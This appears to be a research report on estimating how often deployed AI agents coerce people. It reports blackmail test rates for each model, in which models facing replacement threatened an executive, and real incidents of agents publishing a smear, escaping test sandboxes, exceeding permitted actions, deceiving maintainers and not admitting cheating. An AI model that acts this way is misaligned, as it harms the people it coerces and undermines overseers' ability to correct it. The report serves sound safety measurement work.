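Assuming that every run has exactly 100 decision points is a simplification, because an agent stops when it finishes or gives up. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) models competing outcomes at each attempt: the agent may complete the task, stop safely, exceed its permitted limits (a violation) or continue. If the chances stay constant and nothing else cuts the run short, the probability that the run ends in a violation is the chance of a violation per attempt divided by the chance of any ending per attempt.

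Suppose each run in the fleet has a 1% chance of ending at each decision point, so that it lasts about 100 decisions on average. With a 10⁻⁸ chance of coercion at each decision, about one run in a million is affected. Now suppose that a tenth of the tasks are impossible and the agent keeps trying, with only a 0.1% chance of stopping at each decision point. Those runs last about 1,000 decisions on average, and about one in 100,000 is affected. The expected number of affected runs nearly doubles, from ten a day to 19, even though the chance of coercion at each decision is the same.

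Impossible tasks may also raise the chance of coercion at each decision. Bouke calculates from developers' figures that agents coordinated outside their approved limits about 47 times as often on tasks they never solved as on tasks they solved. Giving agents an easy way to stop can help. In a benchmark of impossible coding tasks that Bouke cites, the option to abort reduced cheating from 54% to 9%.

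Measuring how the hazard changes requires recording when events happen, as well as whether they do. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for a harmless behaviour, claiming a reward early in an episode of up to 20 steps. For each step, the researchers estimate the chance of a claim among agents that have not yet made one. The same method would work for coercion if testers recorded the decision point of the first threat in each run, and when and how runs without a threat ended. Such records are scarce even for more common failures. Bouke examined 102 safety evaluations of agents and found that 87 recorded violations, 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome, and none reported everything needed to estimate the chances of the competing outcomes.

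## From stress-test rates to deployment rates

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the model blackmailed the executive in 96% of samples. Every sample began with an inbox containing emails that revealed both a planned shutdown and a secret affair, and few real tasks involve either. Applying the 96% rate to the running example's 10 million runs a day would therefore give 9.6 million affected runs, which is far too high. Turning the 96% into a per-run rate for deployment requires an estimate of how often real runs resemble the test.

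### Three factors

An agent is unlikely to threaten anyone if it has no reason to, or nothing to threaten them with. The per-run rate therefore splits naturally into three parts:

*p* = P(conflict) × P(leverage | conflict) × P(coercion | conflict and leverage)

The vertical bar means "given". A run contains a *conflict* if someone stands in the way of what the agent is trying to do, for example by planning to shut it down. The agent has *leverage* if it could harm that person, usually because it knows a secret and can send messages. A stress test measures only the third factor, the chance that the agent then makes a threat.

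Suppose that one run in 10,000 contains a conflict, that the agent has leverage in one in 100 of those runs, and that it coerces someone in 96% of the runs with both. On average, 1,000 of the fleet's 10 million daily runs then contain a conflict, 10 of those also give the agent leverage, and 9.6 end in coercion. The per-run rate is about one in a million, as in the running example, even though the agent nearly always coerces someone when it can.

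Errors in the three factors multiply. If each of these guesses is ten times too high, the total is a thousand times too high:

| | Conflict | Leverage, given a conflict | Coercion, given both | Affected runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original guess | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 96% | 9.6 |
| Every factor ten times lower | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.6% | 0.0096 |

The second row amounts to one affected run every 104 days. The original guess could also be too low, but the third factor is already close to its maximum. If conflicts and leverage were each ten times as common and the agent always used its leverage, there would be 1,000 affected runs a day, about 100 times the original figure. Any large underestimate would therefore come almost entirely from the first two factors, which the blackmail test does not measure.

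The factors also have to define a conflict the same way. If any refused request counts, perhaps one run in 100 contains a conflict, but agents presumably make threats in a much smaller share of those runs than in the blackmail test. An analyst who multiplied this broader conflict rate by the test's 96% would predict 960 affected runs a day instead of 9.6.

The formula leaves out some threats. For example, a user might ask an agent to threaten a debtor, or an agent might bluff about evidence it doesn't have. If one in 10 million of the remaining runs contained such a threat, the fleet would have about one more affected run a day.

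Even so, the first two factors are easier to measure than *p*, because conflicts are much more common than threats. In the example, a reviewer who checked a million ordinary runs would expect to find about 100 conflicts, one run with both a conflict and leverage, and at most one threat. These counts would give a fair estimate of the first factor and a rough upper limit on the second.

### The 2025 blackmail tests

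The third factor has received the most attention. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Each model played Alex, an agent that oversaw a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. The researchers varied two possible motives. In some versions, the company was about to replace Alex with another model. In some, Alex had instructions to serve American interests while the company was moving to a more global strategy. The table shows how often each model resorted to blackmail in 100 samples:

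| Model | Replacement and goal conflict | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
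| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

No model blackmailed anyone when neither motive was present, even though the inbox still contained the affair, which could have served as leverage. The blackmail rate also depended on the kind of conflict, so no single number describes how these models behave in conflicts generally. Removing the clash of goals lowered the average rate across the models from 62% to 33%, and GPT-4.1's rate from 80% to zero.

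The rates in the first column are probably higher than the average in real conflicts. The researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two of the Claude models misbehave more often. They also closed off the harmless options with emails implying that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that the executive's likely successors agreed with him. A real assistant could usually appeal to somebody else. Anthropic acknowledged that placing the important facts so close together may have encouraged the models to use them all.

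On the other hand, models may behave better when they classify a situation as a likely test. Anthropic prompted Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Across 500 samples, the model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the cases it classified as real (21.4% of samples) and 6.5% of those it classified as an evaluation (64.8% of samples).

The 55.1% figure still describes an inbox with a shutdown and a secret in it, so it shouldn't be taken as the rate in real use. Anthropic also didn't choose which samples fell into which group, so whatever led the model to call a scenario real may also have made it more inclined to blackmail. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a 2026 experiment, avoids this problem by telling models in one condition that the scenario was an evaluation. Claude Opus 4's rate of harmful behaviour hardly changed, DeepSeek-R1's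 fell somewhat and Claude Sonnet 4's fell a great deal. At least for Claude Opus 4, suspicion of a test may explain less of the gap than the two percentages suggest.

Anthropic knew of no such case in real use in 2025, and nothing in its research suggested that models blackmail people spontaneously. This count of zero known cases does not show how many runs anyone had checked.

### Instructions and audits

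The third factor also depends on how a company sets up its agents. When Anthropic added three lines of rules, including a ban on using personal affairs as leverage, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%.

Permissive instructions raise the blackmail rate. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* repeats the test on seven smaller models, with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Gemma 3 12B blackmailed the executive in 28% of samples, Ministral 8B in 18%, Qwen 2.5 72B in 4% and Llama 3.1 70B in 3%, and the other three never did. The researchers then added three lines telling the model to use all available information, including personal information, and to treat all strategies as acceptable. Ministral's rate rose to 68% and Gemma's to 61%. With safety rules instead, Ministral's rate was 8% and Gemma's was 15%.

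The replication also tested three of the models with only one motive at a time, and none exceeded 1%. But in Anthropic's study, the threat of replacement alone was enough for most of the larger models.

Using the affair as leverage came up in 99% of Ministral's written reasoning and 29% of Llama 3.1 70B's, but Ministral usually went on to send a polite email. The third factor therefore has two parts, noticing the leverage and deciding to use it, and models differ in both. The figures for noticing are approximate because they rely on a keyword search.

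A company can also tell its agents that it may audit them. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* tested stated audit probabilities from 0 to 95% on three models. The rate of harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as the stated probability rose. Warnings about specific consequences, such as layoffs in the engineering team, had no consistent effect.

In the three-factor example, a 49-point reduction would roughly halve the number of affected runs, from 9.6 a day to 4.7. Keeping agents away from private correspondence they don't need could reduce the number further. If that made leverage ten times rarer, there would be about one affected run a day, even if the agents still used it 96% of the time. Anthropic recommends limiting access this way and requiring human approval for irreversible actions.

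### Newer models

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test, meaning it never blackmailed anyone.

Anthropic concluded that the tendency came mainly from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and that later safety training had failed to remove it. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model used no tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer technical account, suggests that the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs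 reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

If this explanation is right, the older models might also have been less dangerous in a real inbox, where the same facts would be scattered among thousands of dull messages, though no one has measured this directly.

A better test score does not always mean a safer model. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI doing nothing wrong in scenarios similar to the test, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set of chats, in which the AI advised users about their own dilemmas, worked equally well and carried over better to other situations.

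Training a model on scenarios like those in the test can lower the measured third factor much more than the real one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training also makes the remaining misbehaviour harder to detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only other released model trained this way, so the perfect scores of later models are better evidence. But a model with a perfect score could still blackmail at a low rate, since the test has a limited number of samples.

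Other kinds of misconduct still occur. Anthropic's 2026 follow-up to the blackmail study presents case studies of agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf.

### The closest case in real use

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post accusing Scott Shambaugh of insecurity and prejudice. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he recounts that he had rejected the agent's code change because the project requires a human to take part in each contribution. The agent then researched his past work and wrote the post. He saw it as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code, and knew of no earlier case of its kind outside a test.

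The post was not coercion as defined here, because the agent published it without making a demand. If the agent had shown him a draft and offered to delete it if he approved the code, that would have been a threat. The case still shows that an agent may not need to find a secret to have leverage. This one built its attack from public records and invented details, so the second factor could be larger than an estimate based only on compromising emails.

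Shambaugh thought it likely that no human had told the agent to attack him, but he did not know who was running it or what instructions it had. The total number of runs, which is needed to calculate a rate, is also unknown. The agent used OpenClaw, free software that Shambaugh says had reached hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and no central operator counts its runs.

### Counts of other misconduct

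Many AI incidents have now been reported, but most involve behaviour other than coercion. In *Scoop*, written for Axios in September, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The types listed included agents escaping from test environments, hijacking websites and trying to avoid monitoring, but not coercion.

That total mixes internal tests with real use, and successful attempts with failed ones. The only denominator comes from Mills's sources, who said that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Dividing the total by that number would not give a deployment rate, because some of the incidents happened outside the tests. Mills also cites a clearer figure from Anthropic. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape from its test environment in 1.5% of runs in which it could not complete the task any other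 way. Like the 96%, this rate applies to a situation that the testers created.

Public databases, by contrast, have fewer cases and no denominator. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022. They included deleted files, cyber intrusions and interference with shutdown controls, but Mawson mentions no blackmail. The Agent Incident Registry has 487 records, about 16 times as many. These totals reflect what each database collects, not how often agents misbehave.

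Some investigations do give the number of both incidents and runs. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents had targeted real people and organisations during a test of hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models, with internet access switched on and the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

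In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI describes deception and social pressure but no threat, so the case is close to coercion but doesn't clearly meet the definition.

Experts disagree about how much such behaviour reveals about agents in general, including two whom Stokel-Walker interviewed for *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks that agents built to find weaknesses, and placed in a flawed or permissive test, did what people had asked of them. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, is more worried, because agents from several developers have taken unauthorised routes when these seemed useful. AISI's findings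 partly support both views. Faulty instructions made the task look impossible in a number of runs, but agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly.

Anthropic's searches of its own records produced much lower rates. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports three incidents in more than 141,000 evaluation runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a larger search that found four cases of models reaching the open internet.

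| Source | Cases found | Out of | Crude rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 10 runs | 122 test runs | 1 in 12 |
| Chan | 3 incidents | 141,000 evaluation runs | 1 in 47,000 |
| The Next Web | 4 cases | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |

None of these three rates measures coercion, and the highest is about 10 million times the lowest. Much of that difference probably comes from how often the models had the opportunity to act this way. AISI deliberately gave every agent internet access. All four cases in the largest search came from evaluations built by one outside partner, where a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Most of the 481 million transcripts presumably contained no such error, so the low rate is a poor guide to what a model does when one occurs. The rates also use different units, since one of the four cases covers four separate runs in which a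 model attacked the same company's website.

Monitoring reports might eventually provide a better denominator. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of completions (single model outputs). If each run contained 100 completions and no run had more than one dishonest completion, up to one run in 5,000 would involve dishonesty. That upper limit is 200 times the per-run rate of coercion in the running example. The summary gives no separate figure for threats, though it reports that the monitoring found no overtly malicious actions.

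Agents' own accounts cannot replace this kind of monitoring. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models AISI tested for cheating on hacking tasks tried to get around the rules. The models did not reliably admit it when AISI asked.

### Incidents per unit of use

Even without an absolute rate, it may be possible to tell whether incidents are growing faster or slower than use. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) compare the two from 2023 to 2025 in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents. They wanted a measure similar to road deaths per mile driven.

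Their incident index averages four series:

- public reports in the AI Incident Database
- OpenAI's figures on content moderation and reports to a child protection organisation
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and similar reports
- lawsuits involving generative AI.

The usage index averages user numbers for Gemini and ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, the number of tokens models process and companies' spending on AI models, with spending counted twice. Trout and colleagues generally set each series to 1 in 2023 before averaging.

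By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.77 and the usage index to 19.26, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen by about 80%, to 0.196. To check this result, Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio, leaving out one or two series at a time. It fell in 44 of the 45 versions, and the exception was partly due to missing data for 2023.

Incidents can increase even as the ratio falls. If the indices accurately measured the per-run rate and the number of runs, *p* would have fallen to about a fifth of its earlier value while *N* grew 19-fold, so the expected count *Np* would have almost quadrupled.

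Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the indices are not very accurate. The incident index mixes actual harm with harm that companies prevented, and its figures depend on press attention, lawyers and companies' efforts to detect abuse. They suspect that public incidents are increasingly under-reported, which would make the ratio fall too fast. Much of the usage data covers consumer chatbots rather than agents working for companies.

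The size of the fall also depends on the data. Trout and colleagues found that the ratio of public incident reports to companies' spending on AI models fell by 91% in two years, while the ratio of OpenAI's moderation cases to ChatGPT messages fell by only 12.5% in one year. The second comparison has the advantage of using figures from one company, but it covers only a single year, and better detection may have increased the number of moderation cases.

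The index doesn't count coercion separately, so threats could have become more common per run while other incidents became rarer. It also doesn't show the absolute rate of incidents, because it is set to 1 in 2023 whether one run in a thousand or one in a billion went wrong that year.

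## What a clean test record can rule out

A clean record, like that of recent Claude models in Anthropic's blackmail test, does not rule out a low rate of coercion. The agent in the running example has a 99% chance of completing 10,000 test runs without coercing anyone, but once deployed it would still coerce someone in about ten runs a day.

### The rule of three

If each run has a chance *p* of coercion and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves open, statisticians usually set its chance at 5%:

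(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* clean runs, the *rule of three* puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of coercion at 3/*n*. The exact limit, 1 minus the *n*th root of 0.05, is slightly lower. For 100 clean runs, the exact limit is 2.95% and the rule gives 3%. The difference matters only for very small tests, such as ten runs, where the exact limit is 26% and the rule gives 30%.

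The table applies the limit to a fleet of 10 million runs a day. The last column shows the chance that the agent in the running example would pass each test.

| Clean test runs | 95% upper limit on *p* | Affected runs a day at the limit | Chance that an agent with *p* = 1 in a million passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 295,000 | 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 | 99% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 30 | 37% |
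| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 | 5% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 | about 1 in 10 trillion |

Showing that *p* is no higher than one in a million therefore takes about 3 million clean runs, which the fleet completes in about seven hours. Reaching 99% confidence takes about 4.6 million. If a single case of coercion occurs in 3 million runs, the 95% upper limit on *p* rises to about 1.6 in a million.

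A clean test record sets only an upper limit on the failure rate. The true rate may be far below that limit, or even zero, and the test cannot distinguish between these possibilities. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation that found no misgrading by an OpenAI model in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as one in 930.

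Clean records also can't show which of two models is safer. Reichherzer and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to compare secret passwords without leaking information through timing. The original and retrained models each typically made no mistakes in 2,000 attempts. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to confirm that the training had made mistakes rarer.

Tests in dangerous situations can rule out more per run. In the three-factor example, ten runs a day contain both a conflict and leverage. If an agent blackmails nobody in 100 samples of such a situation, its chance of coercion there is at most about 3%, which allows 0.3 affected runs a day. A clean record from 10,000 runs of ordinary work still allows 3,000 affected runs a day. But the 0.3 figure is only as accurate as the guesses about how often conflicts and leverage occur, and it assumes that the test resembles the real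 situations.

### Many samples from few scenarios

The rule of three assumes independent runs, and test runs often aren't independent. Suppose the 10,000 runs consist of 200 samples from each of 50 scenarios. If a scenario always gives the same result, 199 of its 200 samples add no information. The test is then equivalent to only 50 independent runs, and the limit rises from 0.03% to 5.8%. For the fleet, this raises the limit from 3,000 affected runs a day to about 580,000.

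Most tests fall somewhere in between. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of samples per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between samples from the same scenario. Dividing the total number of samples by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent runs:

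| Correlation (*ρ*) | Equivalent independent runs | 95% upper limit on *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 3,344 | 0.09% |
| 0.1 | 478 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the limit about 20 times higher. The correction is rough and can make the limit too high for rare events. In a fuller model, the beta-binomial, each scenario has its own rate, and the limit is about 0.2% when *ρ* is 0.1.

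A clean record gives no information about *ρ*, because the results don't vary. Clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for grouped questions, are zero when every sample is clean. A tester has to use an estimate of *ρ* from a more common kind of misbehaviour or, more cautiously, count scenarios instead of samples.

Published results do not always include enough detail to calculate the rate of harm per response. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* examines, reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. If each of the four prompts produced one to five harmful responses, the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

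Repeated sampling can reveal behaviour that a single attempt would miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer to each. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them.

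Testing a model 10,000 times with one wording may reveal little about how it responds to another. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, would respond harmfully about once in a million tries to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For a paraphrase with nearly the same meaning, the estimate was 19%. A tester with a fixed budget who wants to put an upper bound on the rate of coercion across a whole fleet should therefore usually add scenarios before adding samples of each.

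### When the judge makes mistakes

Testers also have to check each run for coercion. Nobody can read millions of transcripts, so they usually give the job to another language model, called a *judge*. Suppose the judge flags every real case but also flags one clean run in 1,000. In the running example, it would flag about 10,000 clean runs a day along with the ten real cases, so only about one flag in 1,000 would be genuine.

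The rarer the behaviour, the more false alarms matter. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when 0.1% of items break a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. Coercion in the running example is 1,000 times rarer than those violations.

If testers know how often the judge errs, they can correct the measured rate. The usual formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out:

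true rate = (flagged rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

where *f* is the false-alarm rate and *s*, the *sensitivity*, is the share of real cases that the judge catches. If a judge flags 3% of runs, with an *f* of 0.1% and an *s* of 90%, the true rate is about 3.2%.

For very rare behaviour, the correction is almost useless. If the judge's actual false-alarm rate is 0.101% instead of 0.100%, it flags 100 more clean runs a day, ten times the number of real cases. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) shows how to convert a limit on the true rate into a limit on the flagged rate. With the same *f* and *s*, a limit of one in a million on the true rate becomes a limit of 0.10009% on the flagged rate. Testers would need more than 3 billion runs to distinguish that from 0.1%, even if they knew both error rates exactly.

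A second judge with the same false-alarm rate would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about ten if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. Asking the first judge again would help much less, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. In tests of several models as judges, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by the same judge were worth only 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings.

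Simple software checks can also reduce the number of runs the judge has to review. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within agreed limits, first counts the violations that software can verify and uses a judge only for the remaining runs. Software can't recognise a veiled threat, but it can detect whether an agent sent anyone a message. If agents sent messages in only 1% of the fleet's runs, the judge would raise about 100 false alarms a day instead of 10,000.

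Missed cases are a more serious problem for a clean record. If the judge catches a share *s* of real cases, the chance of a flag in any run is *sp* (ignoring false alarms), and the rule of three becomes *p* ≈ 3/(*sn*). *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge monitoring agents that handled customers' transactions detected only about a fifth of failure patterns. If a judge missed four in five cases of coercion, 10,000 apparently clean runs would be consistent with up to 15,000 affected runs a day instead of 3,000.

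That calculation requires knowing *s*. *Catching One in Five* points out that a record of zero sets no limit if nobody has checked the judge against independent human reviews. Real cases of coercion are rare, so testers would probably have to write their own threats and see how many the judge finds.

### Importance sampling

The need for millions of runs has led researchers to look for shortcuts. Several recent methods estimate the elicitation probability for a single fixed input from far fewer samples. The best known is *importance sampling*, which has four steps:

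1. Make an altered copy of the model that is much more prone to the behaviour.
2. Sample replies from the copy and pick out the harmful ones.
3. Give each harmful reply a weight, equal to the original model's probability of writing it divided by the copy's probability of writing it.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of samples, including the harmless ones.

Suppose there is only one possible threat. The original model writes it in one of every million replies and the copy writes it in half of its replies, so the threat's weight is two in a million. If 500 of 1,000 samples from the copy contain the threat, the estimate is 500 × 0.000002 / 1,000, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need a million replies, on average, to find one example.

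Angell and colleagues made their copies by *activation steering*. They recorded a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then added the average difference between the two to the model's activity as it wrote. They used a small set of requests to choose the steering strength, because too little steering produces few harmful replies and too much produces replies that the original model would hardly ever write. To keep the weights from varying too much, they also let the original model take over partway through a reply or blended its probabilities with the copy's.

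The estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, the method could estimate rates of about one in 10,000. It also worked for estimating rates of flattery and made-up facts in reply to harmless questions. But the ordinary sampling used for comparison drew only 10,000 replies per request, so a rate of one in 10,000 would produce about one harmful reply. The method's estimates for much rarer replies, including the figure of one in a million for Phi-4, were not checked against ordinary sampling.

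### When the altered model misses a route

Importance sampling can fail badly when a model can produce the same harm in several ways. Suppose the original model makes an open threat in two of every 10 million replies and a veiled threat in eight, for a total of one in a million. The altered copy makes open threats in half its replies but veiled ones in only one in a million.

A test of 1,000 samples from the copy will almost certainly contain about 500 open threats and no veiled ones. The estimate will be two in 10 million, a fifth of the true rate, and repeating the test will usually give nearly the same answer. About one test in 1,000 will include a veiled threat. That threat has a weight of 0.8, so the test's estimate will be about 800 times the true rate. The errors cancel out over a huge number of tests, but a tester who runs only one will probably be falsely reassured. If the copy never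 makes veiled threats, even the average over many tests will be too low.

Reichherzer and colleagues measured this effect by using importance sampling to estimate how often Qwen3-8B would write insecure functions, then comparing the estimates with direct counts. The estimates were accurate when the altered model made the same kinds of mistakes as the original. In one case the altered model produced none of the faulty programs found in the direct count, and two versions of importance sampling gave estimates that were only 1.3% and 1.6% of the true rate. Testers could not have detected this underestimate from the altered model's output alone, because it contained many failures of other kinds.

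In September 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed building the altered model gradually. In each round of their method, Iterative Unalignment, the current copy writes a batch of replies, and training then changes its weights to make the target behaviour more likely. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and it grows stronger when a few replies start to dominate the estimate. Unlike steering, the method can start without examples of the behaviour, but it needs some measurable signal that points towards it.

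Yang and colleagues tested the method on events whose true rates they could calculate separately, mainly whether a particular token appeared in a short text. For events with rates between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method needed over 800 times less computing than ordinary sampling, even counting the computing used to train the copy. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 15 of the true rate. That is imprecise, but 128 ordinary samples would almost never include such an event.

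The gains were much smaller when the event could happen in more ways. For texts that had to contain three particular words in any order, the method cut computing by about 11-fold at best, and ordinary sampling needed less computing for the more common combinations. Threats can take far more forms than three words can. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the weights can be well-behaved even if the copy has missed some of the ways the event can happen.

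### Alternatives to an altered copy

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICML, describes a framework that borrows from molecular simulation. It starts with a finished text, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. A rule that favours unusual results determines whether the new version replaces the old one. After many steps, reweighting the results recovers the original model's probabilities.

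*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* studied a model trained on children's stories and treated very hard-to-read text as the rare event. The extreme cases often repeated one syllable dozens of times. According to the paper's lay summary, 8 million texts were enough to study properties that occur an estimated once in 100 trillion texts. Nobody could confirm a rate that low by counting directly. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own events, it found none of those with a rate below about one in 100,000, although they gave it somewhat more computing than one of their own estimates used.

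Testers can also estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs by measuring it under conditions where it is common and extending the trend. In a 2026 forum post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blended a model with a version of it that no longer refused harmful requests. As they moved the blend towards the original, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell in a nearly straight line. They measured this line where compliance was fairly common and extended it to estimate the original model's compliance rate.

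The 30-fold reduction in rollouts (sampled replies) applies to a narrower task than estimating a rate. Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100 and tried to identify those it would agree to at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method sorted the requests better than importance sampling did, and as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many rollouts. They note that the straight line is an observed pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

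Reichherzer and colleagues also extend a trend, but they estimate its slope from a single batch of about 1,000 labelled samples. They tested rates as low as a few in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count. When the altered model missed some kinds of failure, their method was more accurate than importance sampling, though one of its estimates was only 12% of the true rate. The two methods fail for different reasons, so comparing them is useful: a large gap between their estimates warns that at least one is wrong.

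Another approach leaves the model unchanged. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause a set of replies partway through, copy those that seem to be heading towards the rare event and drop some of the others. Each copy carries a smaller share of the total probability, so the estimate is correct on average however they choose which replies to copy, though a poor choice makes individual estimates less reliable.

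Methods for estimating rare events can return zero even when the true rate is positive. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared ways to estimate how often very small models would produce a particular next token. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling that searched through possible inputs often found no example and estimated the rate as zero. They also found that the best method depends on which errors matter most, so one that tends to overestimate can be preferable when a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm.

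### From single replies to agents

None of these experiments measured an agent carrying out a task with tools:

| Source | Models | What they produced |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Five models for harmful requests, two for flattery and made-up facts | Single replies |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 | Texts of up to 50 tokens |
| Dorman and colleagues | TinyStories-8M | Story passages of 100 tokens |
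| Pernice and Aranguri | Qwen 3 4B | Single replies to harmful requests |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Short pieces of code |
| Liu and colleagues | Small and large language models | Single replies to fixed prompts |
| Parulekar and Liu | Models with one to four layers | One token |

Length is a particular problem for importance sampling, because a reply's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If each ratio is off by 1% in the same direction, the weight is off by a factor of 2.7 after 100 tokens and about 10⁴³ after 10,000. An agent that writes 100 tokens at each of 100 decision points reaches 10,000 in one run. Real discrepancies would partly cancel out, but in long runs the whole estimate could still depend on one or two samples.

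An agent's run also depends on what other people and programs do. Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to conversations by simulating the user, but the estimate would then depend on how realistic the simulation is. Most of the methods need access to the model's internal workings or exact token probabilities, so outside testers often couldn't use them on a commercial agent. Nearly all of them start from a fixed input, so they don't measure how the risk varies across the inputs a fleet receives.

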